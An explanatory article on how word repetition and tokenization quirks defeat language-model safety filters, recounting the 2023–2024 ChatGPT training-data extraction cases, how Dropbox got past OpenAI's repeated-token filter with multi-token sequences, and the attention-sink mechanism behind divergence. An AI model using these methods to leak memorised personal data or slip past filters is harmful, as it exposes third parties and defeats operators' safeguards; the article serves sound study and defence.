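# Word repetition and small token changes that defeat language-model safety filters

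## Tokens, safety filters and the different ways a check can fail

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. Developers train it further to hold a conversation, which produces chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can explain chemistry homework might also help someone make a poison, so developers use refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests. Many also add safety filters, separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. Some of these checks fail on input that looks trivial to a person, such as one word repeated many times, a slight change of spelling or spacing, or meaningless text beside a request. Part of the explanation is that these programs process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

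### How a tokenizer cuts text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these numbers instead of the letters.

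The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into bytes (for plain English, single characters), then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes and applies the same joins in the same order. Common words therefore end up whole and rare ones in pieces. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) found that the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, keeps "trumpet" as one token but splits "flugelhorn" into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

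Small visible changes to text alter how it is split into tokens. In the same tokenizer, "world" in the middle of a sentence is a token that includes the space before it, and the capitalised "World" is a different token with an unrelated number. A reader sees these as the same word, but the model can learn that the two numbers are related only from its training data.

A single vocabulary usually allows the same text to be split into tokens in several ways. The word "cat" with its leading space can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or " c" followed by "at", and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists five splits of "Hello World" from one vocabulary and notes that translation models handled them as completely different inputs. A byte-pair tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, but another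 tokenizer may split it differently. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) gives the example of "bananas", which becomes "bana", "na", "s" under a rule that always takes the longest available token. A tokenizer that began by joining "b" to "a" and "n" to "a" could stop at "ba", "na", "na", "s". A safety filter and the model behind it may well use different tokenizers and so receive different token sequences for the same sentence.

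Language models can usually still read text that has been split into tokens in an unusual way. Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on randomly chosen splits that had not appeared in their training, and the models kept between 73% and 93% of their normal performance on average across 20 benchmarks. This is a safety concern because a small filter may misread a text that a more capable model can still interpret.

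### Attention as a weighted average

The model turns each token number into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. The vectors then pass through many layers, and in most of today's models a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around attention and is the design behind most current language models.

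For every token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the key of each token in view, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

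$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is the query of the current token, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. When a chat model generates text, the sum includes only the current token and the ones before it.

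Take three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now add a fourth token, also with a score of 2. The first token's weight drops to 0.40, although nothing about that token or its score has changed. Weight is a fixed budget, and whatever one token gains the others lose. (Models do not spread it evenly: one token, usually the first, often draws a very high weight whatever it means, and researchers call such a token an attention sink.)

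### The path of a request

In a typical service, a request can go through three checks. First, an input filter scans the request and passes or blocks it. If the request passes, it goes to the downstream model, the language model that generates the answer, which may refuse because of its refusal training. An output filter then checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it.

A block and a refusal can look alike to the user, but different parts of the system produce them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, in which the service returns an error message or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it cannot help. The open-source models in the benchmark showed no sign of working filters, so they appear to rely on refusal training alone.

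According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 combines refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and later analysis of misuse patterns, because no single layer is reliable alone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters on the Fable models also read files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In the Claude apps, many blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of ending in an error.

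Filters come in two broad types. One is the text classifier, a fairly small model that learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text and returns a label or a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such classifiers infer the safety policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. They are therefore prone to errors on harmful text that resembles none of those examples.

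The alternative is to use a language model as a judge. It receives the written policy and the text, and produces a verdict, often after some written reasoning. A developer can change the policy without retraining anything, which helps when a new kind of misuse appears. But the judge is slower and more expensive, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

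Developers often follow a filter that uses little compute with one that uses more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested such a design at Anthropic, in which the first stage screens all traffic and sends roughly a tenth of it to a stronger second stage. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flag there only triggers a second check. Both stages read the answer together with the request, so they can catch an answer that looks harmless on its own. Classifiers and judges also overlap. The two freely downloadable input filters in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, are small language models trained to output a safety verdict.

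Automated judges also disagree on what counts as harmful. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them over about 563,000 exchanges. Their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Judges that assess whether the model complied differed systematically from classifiers that sort text into categories of harm. Agreement rose to about 0.8 only after the researchers removed the contested exchanges, which made up nearly half of the total.

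### Misses and false alarms

A filter is wrong when it passes a harmful text (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the filter passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks, so neither rate measures how often the filter is wrong overall.

The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* filter had a miss rate of 9.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, averaged over seven sets of test prompts. Its developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the test sets. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. At these rates, the filter would stop about 90 of the 100 and block some 43,000 harmless requests. The false-alarm rate on real traffic is probably lower, since test sets contain many borderline prompts and ordinary users mostly ask about ordinary things. Still, the example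 shows why a commercial service needs a very low false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million.

A developer can usually make a filter miss fewer harmful requests by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably fine, so that a harmful one has to look very harmless to get through, and calls this a "safety margin". At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost every question about biology. A retrained filter later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That improvement came from rewriting the filter's rules and training data, so the tradeoff between misses and false alarms is not fixed. In the short run, though, reducing misses can still increase false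 alarms. A filter that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to stop one reported bypass blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

### Three failures behind one word

People use "jailbreak" for almost any way around a safeguard. The word covers at least three different events, which do different kinds of damage.

One way a check can fail is that the filter misses a harmful request. This by itself harms nobody, because the downstream model may still refuse. But the service has lost a barrier and perhaps a warning, since nobody may ever notice a request that triggers no filter.

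Another is a failed refusal, in which the downstream model answers a request it should decline. This can lead to misuse in the usual sense, such as working malware or help with a weapon. The harm depends on what the answer adds to what the person could already get. The bypass of June 2026 led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and judged the bypass minor. Anthropic has an interest in that judgment, though it reports that US government testers rated the safeguards as extraordinarily strong.

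A model can also diverge, which means it drops its trained chat behaviour and emits unrelated text or text memorised from its training data. The output is often nonsense, but at worst it contains someone's personal details or a copyrighted passage, and the people harmed may have had no part in the conversation. Divergence does not require a harmful request, so an input filter that looks for harmful requests may not catch it. The US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between privacy attacks and misuse in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI.

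Language models learn to continue text before they are trained to converse, which helps explain divergence. Zheng and colleagues saw the difference when they gave text split into single-character tokens to models from before and after chat training. The chat models replied fluently, but the earlier versions often seemed to understand the question yet treated the unusual tokenization as misspelling, imitated it, and ended up producing garbled repetition.

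### From a miss to a harmful answer

A harmful request gets a harmful answer only if every layer fails on that request. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to a service with an input filter and a model behind it. The filter misses 20. The model refuses 15 of those and answers 5. The filter's miss rate is 20%, but the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, is 5%. If an output filter stops 4 of the 5 answers, the attack success rate falls to 1%.

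The filter passes 20% of the requests and the model answers 25% of those, so the model answers 5% of all the requests. The 25% has to be measured on requests that passed the filter. Using a figure from a separate test of the model on its own can give a badly wrong result, because requests that pass a filter are not a random sample of harmful requests. Whatever misled the filter might also weaken the model's refusals, or it might garble the request so badly that the model can't make sense of it.

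An attack's success rate also depends on how answers are judged harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored a family of attacks based on translation into less common languages in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers the researchers examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

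The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Two published rates can therefore differ because one team tried once and the other kept the best of many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing such rates makes sense only if the rates refer to quantities worth comparing and each test measures the quantity it is supposed to measure. By that standard, comparing a filter's miss rate from one test with an attack success rate from another cannot show which system is safer.

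## The 2023 and 2024 cases of repeated words in ChatGPT

The best-known cases of repetition disrupting a language model involve ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. The first came in April 2023, when a company got strange answers during a security review. By January 2024, two research teams had used repetition to extract training data from these models, and OpenAI had blocked the technique twice.

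### Ignored instructions at Dropbox

Dropbox, a file-storage company, builds some of its features on OpenAI's models. Such features usually place the user's text inside a template of developer instructions, such as an instruction to answer only from a certain document. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that Dropbox's engineers found that repeated characters in the user's text could make a model ignore those instructions and invent an answer. In a later demonstration, GPT-3.5 was asked a question about a supplied text but produced an unrelated passage about the health of dogs.

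Dropbox published the finding in the summer of 2023. Its engineers took the strange answers for hallucinations, or text the model had made up. That October, they worked out that repeated tokens, not repeated characters as such, caused the effect. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were susceptible. The engineers had not yet shown that some of the output could be copied from training data.

### Training data in the output

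Milad Nasr, a member of another team, had noticed the same behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper, according to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team didn't realise that the model was reproducing training data until 31 July, when it found long passages of the output in a public collection of text. Other people noticed the behaviour in early August and posted about it, also without realising at the time that the text was training data.

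Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that repetition could make GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a ChatGPT model, diverge from its usual chat responses and reproduce passages from its training data. Much of the diverged output was nonsense. It was hard to show that the rest was memorised and not just plausible, because OpenAI kept the training data secret.

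The researchers therefore built a substitute by joining four public collections of text, which other developers had used to train language models, into a nine-terabyte dataset. They indexed it so that a program could quickly look up any passage. They counted an output as memorised if it contained at least 50 tokens in a row that also appeared word for word in the dataset. To choose that threshold, they searched news articles written after the dataset existed for accidental overlaps with it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. They also excluded text with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

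This test rarely mistakes new text for a copy, but it misses copies of anything outside the dataset. To see how many it missed, the researchers manually searched the web for 494 outputs. They found 150 online, while the dataset contained only 70. The automatic count is therefore probably too low, although the manual search also accepted nearly exact matches, which may explain part of the difference.

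For about $200 in fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters long and came from a website's terms of service. Others came from novels, poems, computer code and research papers. With ordinary prompts, 0.02% of the model's output tokens belonged to copied passages. Word repetition raised the rate about 150-fold, and in the team's strongest test more than 5% of the output was copied.

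Some of the copied text was personal. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, then checked each one against their dataset to rule out invented ones. They found real personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Elsewhere the paper reports that dozens of people were affected, so the same details may have come up repeatedly.

This method could confirm a leak only if the text was already in a public dataset, so it would have missed a leaked private document. Although the confirmed leaks were of public material, someone whose phone number is on an old webpage may still not want a chatbot to give it to strangers.

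The total amount of text the model had memorised is much less certain. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token passages, but the researchers warned against relying on this estimate because they had too few samples. They compared ChatGPT with an open model they had sampled far more heavily and guessed that the true figure was in the hundreds of millions of passages, or about a gigabyte of text.

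In a further experiment, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the missing text in 3.5% of cases, while a related model without chat training did so in 75%. Chat training had evidently left the memorised text in the model and only made the model less likely to output it, so an ordinary privacy test of ChatGPT would have suggested that it had memorised almost nothing.

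### Two blocks and a time limit

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published the paper on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow for a fix. OpenAI's first known countermeasure was a filter that rejected requests containing enough repetitions of a single token. Its start date is unclear because Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that OpenAI introduced it after the paper came out, and in another that it was in place by then.

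In December, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as rule violations. Journalists at Business Insider got an ordinary apology instead, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. OpenAI may have changed both a filter and the model's training, but outsiders could not tell. When CPO Magazine covered the paper, OpenAI had made no public statement about it. Reporters who tried to reproduce the leak had either got different output or found that the chatbot worked normally.

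In January 2024 Dropbox's engineers found that the filter detected repetitions of a single token but not repeated sequences of more than one token, which could still make the models diverge. They used such sequences to extract memorised text from GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4, which Nasr and colleagues had not covered.

The first block followed the published evidence closely. Nasr and colleagues had tried words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens and reported that these never caused divergence in the chat model. Dropbox's result shows that this did not hold in general. The results may differ because Nasr's team asked the model to do the repeating, while Dropbox's successful examples already contained the repetition.

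Dropbox's evidence of memorisation was weaker than the earlier paper's. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of the public documentation for a software tool, with over 100 matching tokens across four sentences. The longest match in a single sentence was 43 tokens, below the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis that was very close to one modern translation, though not on every attempt. A model would be expected to have memorised parts of the Bible, but the engineers could not get the same wording by asking for the verses directly. OpenAI confirmed that both results were training-data extraction vulnerabilities.

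Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January 2024. On 29 January its engineers saw that OpenAI had widened the filter, which now rejected one of the reported sequences. Such a quick change suggests that OpenAI extended the existing filter rather than retraining the models, although Dropbox could observe only what the service accepted and rejected.

The same report also found that some very short requests for repetition kept GPT-4 producing text until the connection timed out after ten minutes. The model was working correctly in these cases, since it was repeating the phrase as instructed. Dropbox estimated that a full answer might have taken half an hour. An attacker could send many such requests to run up costs or slow the service for other users. OpenAI added a time limit on its servers, with an error message that advises developers to cap the length of answers, but it did not confirm this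 finding as a bug.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way to use that flaw. For example, a website can reject every message that contains a known malicious database command and still have an insecure database, which attackers can reach with other commands. ChatGPT's vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised its training data and that it could diverge. As Nasr's team had predicted, the first block, a filter for repeated words, stopped one exploit but left both vulnerabilities in place. Dropbox found a closely related exploit about six weeks after the paper was published.

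The wider block also leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. OpenAI could remove it only by making the model memorise less or diverge less, and both are harder than filtering. The filter was still useful because, within days of Dropbox's report, it stopped an easy method that anyone could copy from a news article.

### Leaked data and harmful help

The experiments showed models diverging and leaking data. Nobody in them persuaded a model to help with a weapon or a crime, so they did not measure whether repetition weakens refusals. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that repetition defeats chatbots' safety measures than people often take them to be.

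A model that drops its chat behaviour could plausibly drop its refusals too, since it learned both in the same later stage of training. Nasr and colleagues mention their result alongside earlier work in which hostile prompts led chat models to produce harmful content. But a diverged model's output is mostly unrelated to the user's request, and producing a random passage from a novel or someone's contact details is not a failure to refuse.

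The cases are also poor evidence about filters for harmful requests, since asking a chatbot to repeat a harmless word is not a harmful request. In the clearest miss, from January 2024, the filter seems to have been a narrow check for repetition, so we can learn little from its failure about classifiers for dangerous content.

Dropbox's original finding comes closest to a general safety problem, because a developer's template can contain safety rules, and a model that ignores the template ignores those rules too. In Dropbox's examples, this caused the model to skip questions and invent answers, which is a nuisance for a business and could mislead its customers, but the model did not help anyone do something dangerous.

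### Later tests

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later tested repetition and several other techniques on 17 popular AI products. Its report, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, gives the results as of 10 November 2024, about nine months after OpenAI's second block. Only one product still leaked what appeared to be training data. The company did not name the products, and suggests that older or privately built models may be more at risk.

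Unit 42 reports that repetition leaked training data in 2.4% of attempts. The testers made 25 attempts on each product, or 425 in all, so about 10 succeeded. All of the successes came from one product, so it must have leaked in roughly 10 of its 25 attempts. The average therefore understates the problem in that product and wrongly suggests that the others shared it. The check for memorisation was fairly loose, however. In the example Unit 42 describes, the testers followed a link in the output and found a webpage with the same content.

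The test also covered harmful requests, including those for malware, weapons and encouragement of self-harm. Repetition had a success rate of 0% for every goal other than leaking training data, while some other techniques got harmful answers from the same set of products more than half the time. This is the most direct evidence that plain repetition is a poor way to obtain harmful help. It is not conclusive, because the technique is mainly a way to leak data and developers had had a year to respond to it.

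Memorisation remained a problem after the blocks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chat models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes a method for chat models that first retrains them, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

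*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the most useful follow-up on repetition, Google's test of its own models. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged in about 59% of trials, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash models in about 69%. When the models did not diverge, they had often refused to repeat the text or misunderstood the request. Only about 0.2% of the diverged output matched training data, and the matches were often boilerplate code or web text. If the 0.2% is a share of diverged outputs, Google's 3,750 prompts would have produced four or five copied passages.

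Google knows what it trained on, so unlike Nasr's team, it did not need a substitute dataset. The two leak rates are not directly comparable, because the teams used different prompts and may have counted matches differently. Even so, Google's test shows that a model can diverge easily and leak very little. In a separate test, Google also found that the Gemini 2 models memorised long passages much less often than its earlier models. If that explains the low leak rate, Google has reduced memorisation but largely left the other underlying vulnerability, divergence, unaddressed.

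Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. A current chatbot that refuses to repeat a word may have memorised very little of its training data, or it may have memorised a great deal that a good filter keeps out of its answers. The refusal looks the same either way, so finding out which is true takes a test like Google's, run by someone who can compare the output with the training data.

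## Why long repetition confuses a language model

OpenAI keeps the internal workings of ChatGPT's models secret, so researchers have used open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, to study why repetition causes divergence. The most detailed explanation comes from Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They trace the problem to the attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention regardless of its meaning. They argue that a long run of one word triggers the mechanism that normally turns only the first token into a sink.

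### Why models have attention sinks

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. These weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one, and trained models usually put the spare weight on the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama 3, one of Meta's open models, the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token therefore adds very little to the layer's output, which is useful when no earlier token is relevant.

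Gu and colleagues also counted the heads in which the first token received, on average, more than 30% of the attention. In LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model, 92% of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 90% did on randomly chosen tokens, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means. Models also come to rely on the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model processing a continuous stream of text broke down once the software deleted the first few tokens from its memory. Keeping four of them was enough to prevent this.

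### How the first token becomes a sink

Yona and colleagues describe three steps, with LLaMA-2 as their main example. In the first attention layer, a token gets a low score for attending to itself, so it attends mainly to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its weight goes to itself. Its attention output therefore comes from its own value vector alone, while the output for a later token is a mixture. This difference marks the first token. After the first attention layer, the vectors of first tokens and later tokens fall into two groups that a single neuron can separate perfectly. (A neuron here is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, after the attention step.)

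A few neurons in an early layer then respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that these large values appear abruptly within one layer.

In later layers, the enlarged vector receives a lot of attention. The model rescales every vector to a standard size before it computes attention. This removes the difference in size, but the vector still points in an unusual direction because a few of its entries are much larger than the rest. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key lines up closely with the queries of the other tokens, which gives it high attention scores.

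Because LLaMA-2's first layer has no direct information about which token comes first, it marks a token whose attention output does not mix information from different tokens. In ordinary text, only the first token has this property.

### How a repeated word comes to resemble a first token

If a text repeats one word and every copy has the same value vector $v$, the attention output is $v$ whatever the softmax weights are. With the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier softmax example, the output is $0.67v + 0.24v + 0.09v = v$. Every copy therefore gets the unmixed output that normally marks a first token.

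Most current models use a token's position only when they compute queries and keys. Position can then change the attention weights, but averaging identical values gives the same result whatever the weights are, so copies of a repeated token remain identical through every layer. Gu and colleagues proved this and measured the effect. On text made of one repeated token, the share of attention heads with a first-token sink fell from over 90% to zero in LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. All the copies had enlarged vectors, so the attention spread out among them. In the older GPT-2, the share fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector at the start, so its copies are never quite identical.

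A real prompt also contains other text, such as a start marker and an instruction, and these make the output for a repeated word a mixture again. Yona and colleagues proved that the other text matters less and less as the copies accumulate. Take a sequence $S_n$ of $k$ fixed tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and let $S^*$ be that token standing alone. If $T$ is the model's computation and the subscript picks out the vector of the last token, then

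$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left\| T(S_n)_{\text{last}} - T(S^*)_{\text{last}} \right\| = 0$$

As the repetition gets longer, the vector of the last copy approaches the vector the token would have on its own. A token on its own is a first token, so the model eventually treats the last copy as a first token.

The proof for a single layer is short. Let $p$ be the total weight that the last copy gives to the fixed tokens. The rest, $1-p$, goes to the copies, which all have the value $v$. The output therefore differs from $v$ by at most $2rp$, where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. In any given model, attention scores can differ only by so much, which means that no single token can hold more than $C/n$ of the weight for some constant $C$. With $k$ fixed tokens, this gives

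$$\text{difference} \le 2rp \le \frac{2rkC}{n}$$

Doubling the number of copies halves this upper limit. Yona and colleagues argue that in a model with many layers, each layer can magnify a small difference only by a bounded factor, so the difference still shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows.

The simplest case is one in which all attention scores are equal. Suppose an instruction of five tokens comes before the copies:

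| Copies | Weight on the instruction | Weight on each copy | Weight on all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 95 | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| 495 | 1% | 0.2% | 99% |

These figures illustrate dilution and are not thresholds for any model. Trained models give tokens very unequal scores. If each instruction token had 20 times the weight of a copy, the instruction would still have about 51% of the total weight with 95 copies and 17% with 495. The constant $C$ can also be very large, so the theorem guarantees that the instruction's influence eventually fades but does not establish how soon.

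The theorem builds on an earlier one. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model's vectors for a sequence, and for the same sequence with its last token repeated once more, become almost identical as the sequence grows. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length rounding erases the difference and the model can no longer respond to the two inputs differently. The researchers saw a related failure when they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. Once the row was long enough, the model answered "one". It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit, or when ones and zeros alternated.

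### Tests of the responsible neurons

Yona and colleagues tested their account on four open models: LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and an early version of Mistral. In all four, the vectors of repeated words grew towards the size of the start marker's vector as the repetition continued. The researchers then found the neurons that contributed most to the start marker's large vector and set their output to zero. This shrank the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words. In each model, one or two of the thousands of neurons in the layer accounted for the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the neurons and observed the result.

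Removing the responsible neurons would also remove the normal sink. The proposed repair instead records each neuron's output for the second token, where a sink does not normally form, and holds the neuron at that value for every token after the first. This prevents repeated words from becoming sinks while still allowing the first token to become one.

To check for side effects, Yona and colleagues ran three of the models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The repair changed the scores by between -1.83 and +0.97 points, which they consider negligible. LLaMA-2 improved on four of the five. Mistral got slightly worse on all five, by about 0.7 points on average, so the repair may slightly reduce performance in some models.

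There is less evidence that the repair prevents divergence. Yona and colleagues give example outputs from LLaMA-1 but no success rate. They acknowledge that the repair does not remove the underlying weakness. It stops a neuron from enlarging the wrong vectors, but a long run of one word still dilutes the rest of the prompt, and models still have difficulty distinguishing one long run from another. Some inputs without repetition cause the same internal state, so a rule against repetition does not remove the cause.

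The account does not explain why some words failed to produce sinks in LLaMA-2 even after long repetition. The theorem applies to every token, so these words may converge too slowly to matter in practice, but Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are also involved. They also do not know how a false sink leads to leaked training data.

The theorem covers copies of a single token, but in the second round of ChatGPT cases, Dropbox's engineers made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge by repeating sequences of several tokens. The tokens in such a sequence have different value vectors, so their average should not look like the output of a lone first token. Repeated sequences still dilute the rest of the prompt, which may be enough to disrupt a model without any false sinks. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the test requires access to the models' internal values.

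### How far the account applies to other models

Yona and colleagues found the first-layer behaviour described above only in LLaMA-2, although the other three models had counterparts to the responsible neurons. Later work suggests that newer Llama models also recognise the first token by its unmixed output, but somewhat differently. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 and 3.2 without the start marker and found that the models still identified the first token and enlarged its vector within their first two layers.

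The signal, according to Peng and colleagues, is partly a matter of length. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, much as walking a little way in several directions leaves a person close to where they began. In their simplified model, every value vector has length one and the same similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction. If $c$ is the attention output and $p_i$ are the weights, its expected squared length is

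$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both one. For a token that spreads its weight evenly over 100 different tokens, the sum is 0.01 and, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the length would be about 0.51. The average length also fell in real outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.87 for the first token to 0.59 for the token 64 places later. The formula assumes that the tokens differ. Copies of one token have identical value vectors, so averaging them does not shorten the result, which would explain why a repeated word can produce misleading results in this version of the mechanism too.

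Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct independent test in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced a token in the middle of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as the first token must. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads for which this token was a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. It also rose in the other four models, though in Mistral only from 4% to 15%. But changing the position information in the first token's key barely affected its sink.

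The same researchers then gave the models sequences of one repeated token, with no forcing. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position had an enlarged vector. When they inserted a single different token near the start, the vectors were enlarged up to that token but not after it. This fits the explanation, because every later output is again a mixture, and a fairly short run of copies does not dilute the different token enough to bring the enlargement back. Three of the five models behaved consistently. In Mistral and Pythia, a small open research model, the effect was weaker and depended on the choice of tokens.

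Mistral is the least clear case. Peng and colleagues found that deleting its start marker cut the share of heads with a first-token sink from 87% to 2%, so the sink in the version they tested seems to depend on the marker itself rather than on an unmixed output. If so, the model should not easily treat repeated words as a first token. Yet Yona and colleagues found enlarged vectors for repeated words in an earlier version of Mistral with chat training. No study has compared the two versions directly.

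Some newer designs change the mechanism more deeply. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared attention on natural and repeated text in five models. LLaMA-2 lost its normal sink on repeated text, as in the earlier tests, but GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, kept it. Each softmax in GPT-OSS includes an extra learned term that takes weight but belongs to no token. This term takes a share of the weight when a token appears alone, but almost none when the token is repeated many times. The outputs therefore differ in size, and the model can tell the two cases apart. The convergence theorem assumes that the token weights sum to one, so it does not apply unchanged to this design. However, an instruction before a long run of copies would still lose weight.

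Another approach adds a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, which reduces the need for a sink. Rizwan and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in which gating cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When they tried gating in models with about a million parameters, they did not reproduce this effect, though models that small may be a poor guide to large ones. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, uses gates in a quarter of its layers and replaces ordinary attention in the rest. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks. If gating does remove sinks at full scale, repeated words could not trigger the sink mechanism, but they could still dilute a prompt wherever the model uses softmax.

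### Repetition in models from 2025 and 2026

Commercial models from 2025 still had trouble with repetition. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families to copy text that repeated one word or phrase, with a single different one somewhere in it. All of the models copied less accurately as the text got longer. They placed the different word most accurately when it came near the start, which resembles Barbero and colleagues' result with ones and zeros. Some outputs contained words that weren't in the input, including a passage from one Qwen model about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

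Hong and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter stopped 60% of its attempts, as one would expect if OpenAI's block on repeated words was still running in 2025. They work for Chroma, which sells a database for choosing which text to put in a prompt, so they have a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. They do not claim to know the cause, and copying errors alone can't show that false sinks were responsible.

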